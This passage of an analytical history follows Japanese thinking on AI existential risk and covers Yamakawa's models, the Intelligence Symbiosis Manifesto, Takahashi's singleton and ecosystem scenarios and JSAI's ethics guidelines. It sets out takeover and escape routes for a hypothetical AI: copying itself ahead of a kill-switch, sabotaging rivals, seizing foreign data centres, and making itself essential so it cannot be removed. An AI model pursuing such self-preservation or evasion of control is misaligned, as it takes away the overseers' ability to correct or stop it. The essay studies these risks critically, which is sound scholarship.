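He suggested turning the count into a "half-life" for humanity, by analogy with radioactive decay. He mentioned a model with 10 million people and the share of them who would want to push "the big red button", but gave no probability and did no calculation. In the simplest version, let *N* be the number of actors and *p* the probability that any one of them pushes the button in a given year. If they decide independently and *p* is small, the chance that nobody has pushed it after *t* years is about e^(−*Npt*), so the half-life is about ln 2/(*Np*) years.

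The probabilities below are invented for illustration.

| Actors (*N*) | Yearly probability for each (*p*) | Half-life |
|---|---|---|
| 10 million | 1 in a billion | About 69 years |
| 10 million | 1 in 10 billion | About 690 years |
| 10 billion | 1 in a billion | About 25 days |
| 10 billion | 1 in a trillion | About 69 years |

A rate of one in a billion assumes an extremely peaceful population, and the resulting half-life of 69 years is still shorter than a Japanese lifetime. If the number of actors starts at 10 million and doubles every ten years, the half-life drops to about 25 years. If somebody stops 99 of every 100 attempts, the original half-life rises from 69 years to about 6,900. Yamakawa also mentioned people who stop attempts, but said that including them would make the calculation very complicated, and he wasn't sure how valuable the result would be.

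The model is more useful for showing what matters than for predicting anything. The risk depends only on the sum of everyone's probabilities, so a single actor with a 1% chance of pushing the button each year is as dangerous as all 10 million people in the first row combined, even though an average may not reveal that actor at all.

It can hide a superintelligence in the same way. If Bostrom is right, a machine with a badly chosen goal and enough power has a reason to act, and its *p* could be close to 1. Counting it as one more actor among millions misses almost all the danger. The assumption of independence also fails for software, because a million copies of one AI may all make the same decision. Reducing the number of actors and solving the control problem are therefore separate tasks, and a world with only one actor could still be extremely unsafe.

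Yamakawa himself suggested using AI to advance space exploration so that people could spread out again. If humanity's habitat is much larger than the range of its weapons, no single attack can reach everyone. Distance is a good defence against bombs, but a weaker one against a superintelligence, because it could presumably travel too.

### Whether openness puts more people in the room

WBAI's mission was the open development of brain-like AGI as a "public good for all of mankind". Yamakawa thought the brain suited this because it gave researchers a common plan. Many of them could contribute modules, which would make it hard for anyone to own the result privately. If one group built it privately, the public might not benefit. Sharing the result would also weaken one motive for a race, since everyone would receive it anyway.

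This seems to conflict directly with the small room. If the plans and programs for an AGI are public, anybody with enough computers can build one and leave out the safety features. In the half-life model, openness increases *N*.

Sharing AI might also reduce *p*, the average probability that an actor would push the button. Yamakawa told the Future of Life Institute that AI would widen the gap between those who could use it and those who couldn't, and that the resulting anger could become a breeding ground for war. He proposed a basic income, which in Japan might be 70,000 to 80,000 yen a month. If shared AI made people less desperate, fewer of them would want to push the button. But if openness multiplied the number of actors by a thousand, *p* would have to fall to a thousandth of its previous value to keep the risk the same. The few most dangerous people account for most of the risk, and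 they are probably the hardest to dissuade with a fair share of the proceeds.

A better defence is that open development doesn't require open access. Thousands of physicists can contribute to a particle accelerator without any of them having one of their own. Yamakawa expected the United Nations, governments and companies to control AI together, with some AIs monitoring others, which would fit this arrangement. At MIC's forum he had also suggested a network kill-switch for AI running in the cloud.

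Software is much easier to take home than an accelerator. A kill-switch works only on systems connected to the network it controls, and the chess machine Yamakawa described in 2015 would have had a reason to copy itself elsewhere before anyone used the switch. His case for openness is strong for early research, when there is no dangerous system to copy and outsiders can find mistakes, but it weakens as the work approaches success. He didn't tell FLI when, if ever, WBAI should stop publishing, and he admitted that a good strategy for complete safety remained elusive.

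### An ecosystem of shared intelligent agents

Yamakawa gave FLI a short description, written in July 2015, of the future he wanted. He called it EcSIA, for "ecosystem of shared intelligent agents". It consists of augmented humans and various public AIs, and a superintelligence watches over the balance between everyone's happiness and humanity's survival. The system is too vast and complex for any human to understand completely, but humans can control its basic directions. Everyone receives a proper share of the wealth.

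Yamakawa explained the balance between happiness and survival in the Dentsu-ho interview the following month. He thought people might be happier if they became more alike and got on well, but that a uniform group is easy to wipe out. Survival needs diversity, and behaving differently from others isn't always comfortable. He wanted advanced AI to have both happiness and survival as its highest goals and to use its intelligence to settle conflicts between them.

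Giving the AI two goals is better than giving it one, since each limits what the AI may do to achieve the other. But the two goals still leave out other things people care about, such as freedom and not being deceived. A superintelligence could sacrifice both to keep people happy and ensure that the population survives. Yamakawa had made the same kind of objection to a machine whose only goal concerns the climate.

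EcSIA assumes that the control problem has been solved, as does Tomohiro Inoue's forecast of a jobless economy. It requires people to steer a superintelligence that none of them fully understands, but the description contains no method for doing so. A picture of a good outcome doesn't need one, but the description is much better evidence of what Yamakawa hoped for than of how he expected to get there.

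Yamakawa told the Future of Life Institute that, as "a very personal view", he thought intelligence itself was worth preserving, which went further than most people who worry about existential risk. He argued that if humanity one day lived alongside intelligent aliens, people would start to care about the aliens' survival too, and might come to value the survival of intelligence more than that of their own species.

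He then imagined that humanity's purpose could be to spread intelligence through space. The travellers could be people, AIs, genetically modified beings or even microbes that might evolve into intelligent species. His model was the water bear, a tiny animal that can survive in space in a kind of hibernation. He suggested leaving a record for future creatures to read, for the sake of humanity's honour. He acknowledged that this would literally mean abandoning humanity, although he thought people might survive in some form, for instance by being uploaded into AI.

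Yamakawa said that this purpose would dramatically reduce existential risk. It would, but mainly by changing what counts as a catastrophe, and the same number of people could die.

Bostrom's 2002 definition also refers to "Earth-originating intelligent life", so Yamakawa's view is closer to his than it first appears. But Bostrom's definition is about the potential of that life, and a great deal of intelligence can exist without realising much of it. A paperclip maximizer that filled the galaxy with factories would be intelligent, originate from Earth and be very good at surviving. To call that a failure, Yamakawa needs to say which kinds of intelligence deserve to last and what they should do. He came close when he mentioned a value judgement about what people want to continue, but he didn't make that judgement.

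### Kami and Astro Boy

FLI told Yamakawa that many observers thought Japan more welcoming to robots than the West, and asked whether its view of AI was different. He first said that people everywhere have more in common than not, then mentioned the traditional belief that spirits, or *kami*, dwell in all things. He thought this belief had blurred the boundary between humans and other beings, including robots, which was why characters such as Astro Boy and the robot cat Doraemon live naturally among people.

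This is plausible as an account of cartoons. It is harder to use as an explanation of how Japan received the argument about superintelligence, because much of the Japanese reaction would have looked familiar in Britain or America:

- In December 2014 the Information Processing Society of Japan's magazine ran its article on superintelligence under an English title that promised "Wonder and Horror".
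- In July 2015 the social theorist Shumpei Kumon, who would later propose a ban on AGI, wrote in *プラットフォーム化の21世紀と新文明への兆し* ("The platform century and signs of a new civilisation") that the wave of change bringing superintelligence carried the greatest risk in human history, along with a new chance to evolve.
- In August 2015 Dentsu-ho introduced Yamakawa by saying that readers would remember the news of warnings about AI from Stephen Hawking and Bill Gates. So at least some of this news had reached Japan.
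- At the first meeting of JSAI's AGI interest group, also in 2015, Seiichiro Sakurai argued that people would lose a race with machines and with it their jobs, so AGI researchers and social scientists should redesign society together. Arisa Ema asked the same group to start managing the risks before there was a crisis.

The fears continued after the boom settled down. In *AI 脅威論の正体と人と AI との共生* ("The true nature of AI-threat theories, and symbiosis between people and AI"), Satoshi Kurihara lists worries about jobs, biased data and autonomous weapons. He also includes a controversy over an AI imitation of the late singer Hibari Misora. Blurring the boundary between people and machines can evidently upset people as well as reassure them.

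The reaction to shogi programs also fits poorly with the idea that Japan, the country of Astro Boy, is comfortable with intelligent machines. Hitoshi Matsubara, JSAI's president in 2015, later recalled that people looked down on the programs and their developers while the programs were weak. When the programs became strong enough to challenge human players, researchers received threats, even though the programs only played a board game.

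This evidence doesn't rule out an effect of culture. It consists mostly of specialists' opinions, and a few examples can't establish whether the average Japanese person was more or less worried than the average American. Culture does seem to have influenced the kind of future some researchers hoped for. JSAI's ethics committee wanted a statement that reflected a Japanese sense of living alongside machines, and Matsubara has said that building Astro Boy is his personal goal. But a person can want to live with robots like Astro Boy, whose author made him good, and still fear that the first powerful ones will be dangerous.

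### The ecosystem becomes a manifesto

Yamakawa returned to the idea of a shared society about ten years later, with much less confidence in human control. *Proposing the Post-Singularity Symbiotic Researches* starts from the premise that humanity cannot control superintelligence as it wishes, and looks for ways to improve people's chances anyway. In the 2024 article, Yamakawa criticises alignment research for treating superintelligence as a tool and suggests "mutual alignment" (相互アライメント), in which people and superintelligences adjust to each other and respect each other's dignity.

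On 13 June 2025 he published a one-sentence statement under his own name. The announcement, *The Intelligence Symbiosis Manifesto* (2025), presents a future in which "diverse intelligences" live together and protect each other's well-being as humanity's most promising route. It contrasts this with a Western emphasis on guardrails and alignment, and appeals to Japan's tradition of welcoming robots as companions. The early signatories included Matsubara, Satoshi Hase, the novelist from JSAI's ethics committee, and Roman Yampolskiy, an AI safety researcher in the United States. Yamakawa reports in *The 2nd Intelligence Symbiosis Dialogue* that nearly 200 people had signed by the time of a later event.

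EcSIA (2015) put a single superintelligence in charge, with humans controlling the system's basic directions. The manifesto's supporters now expect unilateral control to fail as AI becomes more capable. The Intelligence Symbiosis Chapter's *The 1st Intelligence Symbiosis Dialogue Report* (2025) recommends a society of many AIs with different values, which it compares to the "eight million gods" of Shinto.

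Instrumental convergence, however, had become more prominent. In his talk at that event, Yamakawa warned that a superintelligence might betray people and push them aside to pursue goals such as self-preservation. His proposals included an "AI immune system", in which other AIs watch for rogue ones and restrain them, and a mutually beneficial treaty between humans and AIs.

Both sides of a treaty need something to offer. When an audience member asked what people could offer AIs, Yamakawa answered that biological societies had become robust over long periods and that AIs could use this robustness as a reference. This is a weak bargaining position, because a superintelligence could study biological societies without sharing power with them, and might need to study them only once.

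The participants also discussed why more people hadn't signed. Some thought that an intelligence explosion would leave people so far behind, so quickly, that symbiosis was unrealistic. This objection is especially serious for Yamakawa because he had told FLI in 2017 that the explosion might take a few days.

A reader of the English announcement objected that equal coexistence with a superintelligence would require a solution to the alignment or control problem. A defender replied that the manifesto implied spending more on that problem, and that people should also prepare for an AI that was neither fully aligned nor fully misaligned. Such preparation is sensible as a second line of defence, but the AIs in the immune system present the same problem as the rest, because somebody has to make sure that they want to protect people.

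## Koichi Takahashi's scenarios and the doubt about a single superintelligence

Yamakawa's "AI immune system" needs more than one powerful AI, because a lone superintelligence would have no equals to restrain it. Koichi Takahashi, a researcher at the Japanese institute RIKEN, examined whether one system could end up without equals. In *Scenarios and branch points to future machine intelligence*, Takahashi (2023) sorts the long-term future of AI into four outcomes and looks for the physical and social limits that determine which one occurs.

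The 2023 text is an English translation. Takahashi presented the Japanese original at JSAI's conference in June 2018 and revised it for the society's journal that November. Although this was just after the period covered here, the paper is useful because it develops ideas discussed during those years. Takahashi thanks Yamakawa for technical advice and cites a 2017 work of his for the idea of an AI ecosystem.

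### Bostrom's route to a singleton

Bostrom uses "singleton" to mean a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. He borrowed the word from set theory, where it means a set with one member. The agency could prevent any threat to its supremacy and control the major features of its domain, including taxation and the allocation of territory. It could be a world government or a machine.

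The machine's route starts with a seed AI, a program that can improve itself. According to the summary in *A Road Map to Strong Intelligence* (2020), this might take only minutes or days, after which the system could invent technologies much faster than people and disable competing projects. By then it has what Bostrom calls a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough for complete world domination.

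A six-month lead is decisive if AI goes from human level to superintelligence in a week, but worth little if that takes thirty years. The leader must also be willing to use its lead. Human organisations have sometimes held back from seizing power, and *Possibilities and Implications of the Multi-AI Competition* (2022) repeats Bostrom's argument that what restrains them would restrain an AI less. The paper accepts this argument but denies that a singleton must follow.

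### Four outcomes

Takahashi's outcomes run from the least capable machines to the most powerful:

- In the upper-bound scenario, machines designed by people never learn to operate without human instructions.
- In the ecosystem scenario, machines do become autonomous, but their improvement stops before any of them can gain a decisive advantage. The result is a network of agents that depend on each other.
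- In the multipolar scenario, a decisive advantage is technically possible, but something else prevents anyone from gaining it, such as a treaty or rivalry between the agents. A change in the balance of power, or terrorism, could still produce a singleton.
- In the singleton scenario, one agent improves itself until it has a decisive advantage.

Takahashi took two of these from Bostrom but made the test for a decisive advantage stricter by requiring the leader to have an effective countermeasure to every possible move by its opponents. Few conquerors in history would have met this standard. A system could dominate the world in Bostrom's sense and still be vulnerable to an attack that nobody had thought of, so the doubt about a singleton comes partly from the stricter definition.

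Takahashi's doubt also comes from his assumptions that people will eventually develop any technology that physics allows and that pays for itself, that inventions spread to everyone after a certain time, and that temporary imbalances of power even out. In Bostrom's scenario, the leading project disables its competitors to stop inventions from spreading and power from evening out. Takahashi does allow for an exception, in which an imbalance arises by chance and becomes permanent.

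### Six constraints

Takahashi's constraints cover the machine's design, its hardware and its surroundings.

1. Autonomy. A machine has to cope with exceptions and changing conditions before people can leave it alone. If the brain's abilities come from computation, an artificial system that does the same computation should have the same abilities, so nothing in physics forbids this. Takahashi thinks nobody yet knows what it would cost, or how much depends on having a body.

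2. Improving its own structure. The question is whether a system can design a better system while its computing power stays the same. This is much easier if the design has separable parts. For example, ten modules with ten possible versions each can be combined in ten billion ways, but if each module can be judged separately, a hundred tests are enough. No one has shown that a human-level machine, or the brain itself, can be divided up so neatly.

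3. Energy. Erasing one bit of information at room temperature costs at least 2.87 × 10⁻²¹ joules, a minimum known as the Landauer limit. A transistor uses about 10⁻¹⁷ joules each time it switches, roughly 3,500 times as much. Quantum and DNA computers might avoid the limit because some of their operations do not erase information.

4. Updating the hardware. Once a system has the best programs its chips can run, it needs better chips. New physical effects have to be tested, and each experiment takes as long as the physical process takes. Simulation is often no faster, because simulating a material's basic properties requires calculation at an even finer level than the material itself.

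5. Relative advantage. Among agents with similar resources, the winner is likely to be the one that best predicts the others. But the cost of many predictions grows exponentially. If each further step of foresight takes ten times as much computing, a thousandfold lead in computing gives only three more steps.

6. Locality. No signal travels faster than light, so a system spread over a large area reacts slowly. It can station copies of itself in distant places, but the copies then have to agree. Takahashi cites a theorem about distributed computers that applies when the connection between them fails. They must either stop answering or risk giving inconsistent answers.

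If Takahashi is right about the second constraint, the separate modules in Yamakawa's whole brain architecture approach would make it easier for the finished machine to redesign itself. Takahashi, who later listed WBAI among his affiliations, mentions the engineering advantage of the modules but not this drawback.

Physics limits how much a machine can calculate with a given amount of energy, but the limit is far too high to protect anyone from a superintelligence. Takahashi estimates that the brain makes about 10¹⁶ calculations a second on 10 watts, or 10⁻¹⁵ joules per calculation. He puts the theoretical minimum for a comparable digital calculation at about 10⁻¹⁸ joules, so a machine at that limit could do the work of a thousand brains on the same 10 watts. His own formula gives a minimum nearer 10⁻¹⁹ joules, which would raise the figure to ten thousand. Even at the brain's efficiency,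 a million brains' worth of calculation needs only 10 megawatts.

The fourth constraint is more serious, because it counts directly against Yamakawa's forecast of an intelligence explosion within days or months.

These conditions lead to the four outcomes as follows:

| Outcome | What would have to be true |
|---|---|
| Upper bound | People cannot build an autonomous machine at a realistic cost, or a simpler machine that improves itself until it becomes one |
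| Ecosystem | Machines become autonomous, but technical or physical limits keep a decisive advantage out of reach |
| Multipolar | The advantage is within reach, but treaties, rivals or limits on the machines' appetite for resources keep anyone from gaining it |
| Singleton | One agent gets past or avoids every constraint, including the resistance of its rivals |

Takahashi comes closest to Bostrom's control argument when he discusses why machines would acquire resources. He reasons that better predictions help an agent achieve its goals, so autonomous agents will tend to acquire computers, sensors and whatever else improves their predictions. This is instrumental convergence, but the argument from prediction is his own. He thinks the outcome, a singleton or a multipolar world, may depend on whether designers can limit this tendency. But he doesn't discuss what the agents' final goals would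 be, and he doesn't use the orthogonality thesis in his classification.

### One system at the branch points

A Tokyo company might build a computer chip design system that improves faster than any other system in the world. If it needs help whenever something unexpected happens, it is a useful tool and the outcome is the upper-bound scenario. Alternatively, it might be able to run the whole laboratory by itself.

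In Takahashi's scenario, the system first rearranges its own modules and soon becomes much better at its job. The gains then shrink because its programs are close to the best its chips can run. Takahashi describes two ways it could advance further. In an inward intelligence explosion, the system keeps improving its own hardware, and in an outward one, it takes control of most of the world's computers.

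On the inward route, a system's lead depends on how quickly it can develop new hardware through experiments and how quickly rivals copy it. Takahashi gives no formula for this, but a simple one illustrates it. If each new generation of hardware multiplies the system's power by *g* and takes *c* months to develop, and rivals copy every advance after *L* months, the leader eventually stays ahead by a factor of *g*^(*L*/*c*). The figures below are invented and assume that *g* = 10, *L* = 12 and each further step of foresight needs ten times as much computing.

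| Time per hardware generation | Lead over rivals a year behind | Extra steps of foresight |
|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 10 times | 1 |
| 3 months | 10,000 times | 4 |
| 1 month | 1 trillion times | 12 |

The Tokyo system gains one extra step of foresight for each generation that fits into its rivals' delay. If new chips take a year to develop, it never gets far ahead, and the world stays multipolar or becomes an ecosystem. If they take a month, its rivals may be unable to catch up. The system can also shorten *c* by finding a quicker kind of experiment, or lengthen *L* by keeping secrets and sabotaging its rivals, so neither number can be assumed to stay constant.

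A singleton could also arise by luck, even in a world where leads normally disappear. Takahashi uses the term "frozen accident" for a case in which an agent gains a temporary lead by chance and makes it permanent before the others catch up.

On the outward route, the system spreads to data centres abroad. London is about 9,600 kilometres from Tokyo, so a message and its reply take at least 64 milliseconds. A rival machine in London that reacts in one millisecond could make dozens of moves in that time. The Tokyo system therefore has to let its London copy act alone. If the cable fails, the copy must wait or act on old information.

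This is a real handicap against other fast machines but hardly matters against people. Light could travel to the far side of the Earth and back in about 0.13 seconds, and Takahashi gives the brain's response time as about 0.1 seconds. A system the size of the planet could react to a person almost as quickly as another person would, and much faster than a government would.

The copies may not need to communicate much, either, because they can work separately towards the same final goal. Takahashi's theorems concern shared information, so they imply that a single worldwide mind would be difficult, but they don't rule out a single worldwide purpose. Bostrom's definition requires only that purpose and the power to enforce it.Slow decisions don't necessarily prevent enforcement, since governments collect taxes and defend borders even though many of their decisions take weeks.

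The logarithm in the fifth constraint is also less reassuring than it seems. In shogi, the number of possible continuations grows exponentially with each move, so a faster program searches only a few moves further ahead than a slower one, yet it usually wins. Takahashi could fairly answer that shogi has no chance events, hidden pieces or third player, while the leader in his scenario would have to predict an entire open world.

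Takahashi gives good reasons to doubt that a small lead would automatically become world domination, but weaker reasons to think that it couldn't. His stated purpose was to identify the branch points rather than to predict the future.

### An ecosystem that nobody can switch off

The ecosystem scenario has no singleton, but in the English abstract Takahashi calls its agents "virtually unstoppable". He compares them to the internet and the electricity grid, which people now depend on too heavily to shut down. He adds that if the agents or their connections are complex enough, nobody will be able to predict how the ecosystem as a whole will behave.

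Takahashi's scenario does not require superintelligence. It allows for ecosystems of agents below, at and above human level. Autonomous machines would spread because they save money, and companies would want them to work for longer and longer without instructions. Someone who rejects every step of Bostrom's argument after the first could still expect people to lose the ability to switch their machines off.

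*A Road Map to Strong Intelligence* reaches a similar point from the opposite direction. It dismisses the singleton as a serious existential risk because several agents would take part in any intelligence explosion. It then treats the case of several agents as an instance of the control problem, the problem of making machines do what people want.

People in an AI ecosystem may still have some control over it. Nobody can turn off a country's electricity permanently, but engineers replace power stations, and governments regulate prices and decide where the cables go. People might govern an AI ecosystem in the same piecemeal way, as long as they can remove a bad agent without bringing down the rest. Unlike a power grid, however, an agent with a task to finish has a reason to make itself hard to remove, and one good way to do that is to become essential to a hospital or a bank.

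Interdependence protects people only while AI agents also depend on them. Cities and horses depended on each other until engines could do the horses' work. If AI agents came to maintain their own power stations and chip factories, they could still need each other but no longer need people. Takahashi expects agents to become interdependent with human society "in a relatively short period of time", but he doesn't discuss how long the agents would continue to need people.

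Unlike Yamakawa's EcSIA, Takahashi's ecosystem has no superintelligence as overseer and no promise that anybody will steer it.

### The AI and Society study group

The other setting for these discussions was the AI社会論研究会, which calls itself the AI and Society meeting in English. The group says it was founded on 5 February 2015, four days before JSAI's ethics committee discussed FLI's open letter. Takahashi later dated the meetings to 2014 in one description and 2015 in another, so the group's date is the best available.

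The group wanted to discuss AI's influence on society from the perspectives of humanity (meaning philosophy), economics, law, politics and sociology, which it abbreviated as HELPS. Researchers, businesspeople, officials and artists took part. According to the statement, Japan had less academic research of this kind than Europe and America, and the subject deserved discussion whether or not AI transformed society dramatically in the fairly near future.

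The economist Tomohiro Inoue signed the statement as co-founder but named no other founder, so the evidence for Takahashi's part in the group is indirect. Takahashi edited the September 2017 feature in JSAI's journal with Inoue, and he later gave the meetings as his first example of academic work on AI governance in Japan. His scenarios paper also thanks Hitomi Sano for help with editing and figures. Sano's *Analysis of the AI and Society Meeting in Japan* (2019) sorted the group's themes by discipline and examined who had taken part. Keio University, where Takahashi also works, has had a separate body called the *AI & Society Laboratory* since July 2016.

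There is no direct evidence that the group read Bostrom. Its statement mentions neither him nor superintelligence, and neither does the abstract of Sano's analysis. Takahashi knew *Superintelligence*, since he cites the 2014 English edition, and it would be a little surprising if nobody mentioned the book at a meeting about AI's effects on society. But he could easily have read it on his own or heard about it from Yamakawa.

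### Later uses of the scenarios

The keywords of *Scenarios and branch points to future machine intelligence* changed when the paper was translated into English. The 2018 conference entry lists "intelligence explosion", "technological singularity" and "AI ecosystem". The 2023 translation omits "AI ecosystem" and adds "AI alignment" and "thermodynamics of computation". A reader searching for early Japanese work on alignment could find the translation and wrongly conclude that Takahashi had used "AI alignment" as a keyword for the original.

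In *Governance Forms in the Age of Superintelligence*, Misaki Inoue (2026) describes the ecosystem scenario as "originating in Japan". Inoue traces it to Yamakawa's 2017 interview with the Future of Life Institute and says Japanese alignment researchers developed it further. A Japanese origin is plausible for the scenario as a named alternative to Bostrom's two. Its exact lineage is less clear, because the English text of Takahashi's paper cites a 2017 work by Yamakawa that is missing from its list of references.

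Misaki Inoue matches the scenarios to Aristotle's forms of government, which depend on how many rule and for whose benefit:

| Scenario | Rulers | If it goes well | If it goes badly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singleton | One | Monarchy | Tyranny |
| Multipolar | A few | Aristocracy | Oligarchy |
| Ecosystem | Many | Polity | Mob rule |

The ecosystem is presented as the most desirable of the three, partly on the argument that instrumental convergence would make AIs protect the network, since its collapse would threaten their own goals. That gives them a good reason to maintain the parts they need, but it would protect people only if people were among those parts. A government of the many can still exclude most of the population, as Athens did in Aristotle's time.

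Yamakawa raised the dispute again on 1 August 2025, at the thirtieth meeting of JSAI's interest group on AGI. According to the panel report by SIG-AGI (2025), he said that Bostrom discusses singletons in detail without concluding that they are inevitable, while researchers such as Takahashi consider a multipolar future more likely. This blurs Takahashi's distinction between his multipolar scenario, in which a singleton could still emerge, and his ecosystem scenario, in which it could not.

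Another panelist, Rafal Rzepka, suggested that a system short of computing power might try to use the resources of the major conversational AIs. Yamakawa replied that this was why the singleton hypothesis existed. Rzepka's example is also a small-scale version of Takahashi's outward explosion. Yamakawa thought that if a singleton did arise, the main question would be whether it was benevolent, and that people might fare relatively well if it valued diversity. How well people fare depends less on the number of machines than on the machines' goals, which Takahashi's branch points leave out.

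In 2023 Takahashi and others founded the AI Alignment Network (ALIGN), a non-profit, which he introduced at a public forum in Yokohama on 30 June 2024. In his abstract, published in OIST's *WCCI 2024 Open Forum on AI Governance* (2024), he praised Japan's active discussion of AI governance but said that the long-term risks had drawn "relatively little attention" there and that few Japanese researchers worked on them. In his slides, *Building an AI Safety Research Ecosystem in Japan* (2024), he called this a "missed opportunity" for a country with many researchers and a prominent role in international governance.

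He was comparing Japan with countries such as the United States and Britain, where safety organisations were multiplying, so "relatively little" doesn't mean none. He had a reason to stress the gap, since he was presenting an organisation meant to fill it. But he had taken part in the earlier Japanese debate and could have claimed more credit for it. In the same slides he listed his 2018 paper among the network's research projects.

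## Ethics guidelines, government drafts and the 2017 meetings

Much of the governance work that Takahashi praised in 2024 dates from 2016 and 2017, when JSAI wrote a code of ethics, MIC drafted principles for AI developers, and a Cabinet Office advisory board studied AI's effects on society. Official texts are better evidence of what a group could agree to publish than of what any one member feared, because controversial ideas are often dropped before a committee approves a text.

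### From ten clauses to nine

The ethics committee of the Japanese Society for Artificial Intelligence (JSAI) presented its draft code at the public debate of 6 June 2016. The draft was meant for everyone who researches or develops AI, while the final guidelines of February 2017 apply to JSAI's members. Syun Tutiya sorted clauses 2 to 10 of the ten-clause draft by subject in his slides for the debate, which are on JSAI's website. Slides on the Cabinet Office's website summarise the nine final articles. These two sets of slides are enough to show roughly what changed, without the full text of the draft. The table matches the draft clauses and final articles by subject.

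| Subject | Draft clause, 2016 | Final article, 2017 |
|---|---|---|
| Honest conduct | 2 | 6 |
| Fairness | 3 | 4 |
| Professional self-improvement | 4 | 8 |
| Checking results and warning of dangers | 5 | 7 |
| Communication with the public | 6 | 8 |
| Obeying the law | 7 | 2 |
| Not harming others | 8 | 2 |
| Privacy | 9 | 3 |
| Accountability | 10 | 7 |
| Safety and controllability | Not in Tutiya's list | 5 |
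| AI's own compliance with the guidelines | Not in Tutiya's list | 9 |

Tutiya left out clause 1, which may have covered contribution to humanity, as Article 1 does. If that was all it covered, the committee added controllability and Article 9 after the debate. These are the two subjects closest to the control problem, although under Article 5 members are only asked to keep controllability in mind.

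The preamble changed in the opposite direction. The JSAI draft warned that research could harm society whether or not the researchers intended it, but the final Japanese text mentions only 悪用 and 濫用, deliberate misuse and overuse. Neither term covers a warehouse robot that pushes a person aside because its objective was badly chosen. Accidents of this kind were the ones the committee had found convincing in September 2016, so their omission from the preamble is odd. Article 1 still requires members to try to remove threats to human safety, and Article 7 requires them to warn of potential dangers.

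### What Article 9 requires

The official English version of JSAI (2017) states that AI must follow the same policies as JSAI's members "in order to become a member or a quasi-member of society". The Japanese differs slightly because its verb, 遵守できなければならない, means "must be able to comply". It reads like an entry requirement, while the English sounds more like an order to AI.

Article 9 requires an AI to meet the standard only if people want to treat it as a member of society. It does not apply to an AI that nobody proposes to admit, such as a factory robot or a paperclip maximizer.

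Matsuo gave several reasons for the article when he announced the guidelines. He compared it to Isaac Asimov's fictional Three Laws of Robotics, because the guidelines would apply to what researchers made as well as to the researchers. He thought Astro Boy and Doraemon had made it easy for Japanese people to imagine AI as a member of society. He also mentioned a debate in the European Union about giving robots legal personhood. But his main purpose was to make people ask what it would mean for a machine to be a member of society and comply with the guidelines.

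Eight months earlier, Matsuo had worried that people outside the field would rush to issue "three laws of AI". His own committee produced Article 9, which is the closest thing to such a law in the guidelines.

Tutiya may have supplied part of the idea, though no record shows that the committee took the article from him. In his slides, he called for a "meta-clause" under which people would obey the code and have it obeyed (遵守させる). The Cabinet Office slides use the same causative verb to summarise Article 9 as making AI obey ethics. Tutiya probably meant that researchers should hold one another to the code, but the next item on his slide mentions "the machine question", a phrase philosophers use about the moral standing of machines.

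Matsuo explained further at JSAI's public debate in Nagoya on 24 May 2017. According to JSAI's English report, he said that the technology did not yet exist, but that a high-level AI should obey the guidelines once somebody created it. JSAI's Japanese report, *【開催報告（詳細版）】2017年度人工知能学会全国大会「公開討論：人工知能学会 倫理委員会」（2017/5/24）* (2017) ("Detailed report of the public debate"), adds that if that AI makes another AI, the second one must obey the guidelines too.

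An intelligence explosion starts with an AI that builds further AIs. The committee had considered such an explosion unrealistic in 2016, but Matsuo was now willing to write a rule for AIs that build other AIs, without claiming that they were likely. The English report omits this step, so English-speaking readers would miss how close he came to Bostrom's subject.

Requiring every generation of AI to follow the guidelines does not ensure that each one will. If each AI had a 99% chance of building a successor that follows them, the chance that all of the first 50 successors would do so is only about 60%. These figures are invented, but they show why someone who believes in an intelligence explosion would want to know how each machine would pass the guidelines on to the next.

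Value alignment differs from Article 9 mainly in that it is a task for the people who design an AI, and it starts before the machine exists. The engineers of a care robot, for example, have to find out what elderly residents want, turn it into a training objective and check what the robot has learned. Article 9 alone would give the care home's manager grounds for refusing to treat a badly behaved robot as a colleague, but it would give the engineers no instructions. It also applies rather late, since a dangerous machine can do harm without being admitted to society.

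The content also differs, because the committee wrote the first eight articles for professionals. Under Article 8, members of JSAI "always strive for self-improvement" and help others do the same. The committee meant that researchers should keep learning. If the article were applied literally to a powerful AI, the machine would have to improve itself and help other machines improve, which is the process Bostrom hoped people would be very careful about starting.

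### Foreign institutes in official papers

The official papers mention FLI and Bostrom's institute more often than they explain why those bodies existed. Kayo Nishishita and three colleagues presented the most thorough early account, *人工知能やロボットの社会的影響に関する先行的研究動向* ("Trends in early research on the social effects of AI and robots"), in October 2015. Three of the four worked at RISTEX, a public institute that funds research on technology and society, and the fourth at a government institute for science policy.

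They studied FLI's open letter, the attached research agenda and the 37 grants from FLI's first funding round. Their summary includes the long-term half of the agenda, with its questions about keeping meaningful human control over a capable general AI. They counted 11 long-term projects among the grants, five of them about superintelligent machines. No grant went to a researcher in Asia.

Nishishita and colleagues were careful readers, but even they explained research on an intelligence explosion as research on "the so-called singularity", the term their audience already knew. They called the statement that AI systems must do what people want a powerful declaration. They thought it showed confidence in the future that the letter's supporters were creating, but the supporters had meant it as a condition that a system might fail to meet.

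The survey ended with a recommendation. Japan had no research framework that covered both short- and long-term problems from technical and social perspectives, and the authors wanted Japanese researchers to join this kind of work. RISTEX started a programme of its own in autumn 2016, called 人と情報のエコシステム ("The ecosystem of people and information"). The Cabinet Office slides list five projects from its first year. They were about:

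- helping people notice the variety of values involved in technology, led by Arisa Ema
- guidelines for information technology that supports a Japanese idea of well-being
- healthcare and a self that changes through reflection and dialogue
- scenarios of the social problems that information technology might cause
- future institutions for AI and robots, based on law, economics and management

No project title mentions control or superintelligence. RISTEX had created the interdisciplinary programme its staff had said was missing, but its questions differed from FLI's. The survey may not have caused the programme, since a funding agency has many reasons to start one.

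The Cabinet Office set up its advisory board on AI and human society in May 2016. The slides on its website must date from about March 2017, because they include JSAI's final guidelines and describe an event in April as still to come. They list FLI, MIRI, Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute and the Cambridge centre on existential risk, along with OpenAI and several American government reports.

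The list probably came from earlier work by board members Matsuo and Ema. Ema had described the same four institutes to JSAI in 2015. The Cabinet Office also included the 2016 article by Matsuo and Nishida, which names FLI, MIRI and OpenAI, in the board's meeting papers.

The slides give little explanation of why these institutes were worried. They summarise Bostrom's position as being that superintelligence will come sooner or later, so people should develop it ethically and for humanity's benefit. The prediction is more definite than Bostrom's own estimate. Almost everyone could agree with the recommendation, and because the slides leave out orthogonality and instrumental convergence, it sounds like general advice about responsible technology.

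Under the heading 制御不能問題 ("the problem of uncontrollability"), their summary of Stanford's hundred-year study says that research, probabilities, early effort and guidelines can reduce anxiety about the singularity. The aim is to reduce the public's fear. An engineer who accepted Bostrom's argument would want to reduce the danger first, and might not mind if some of the fear remained until then.

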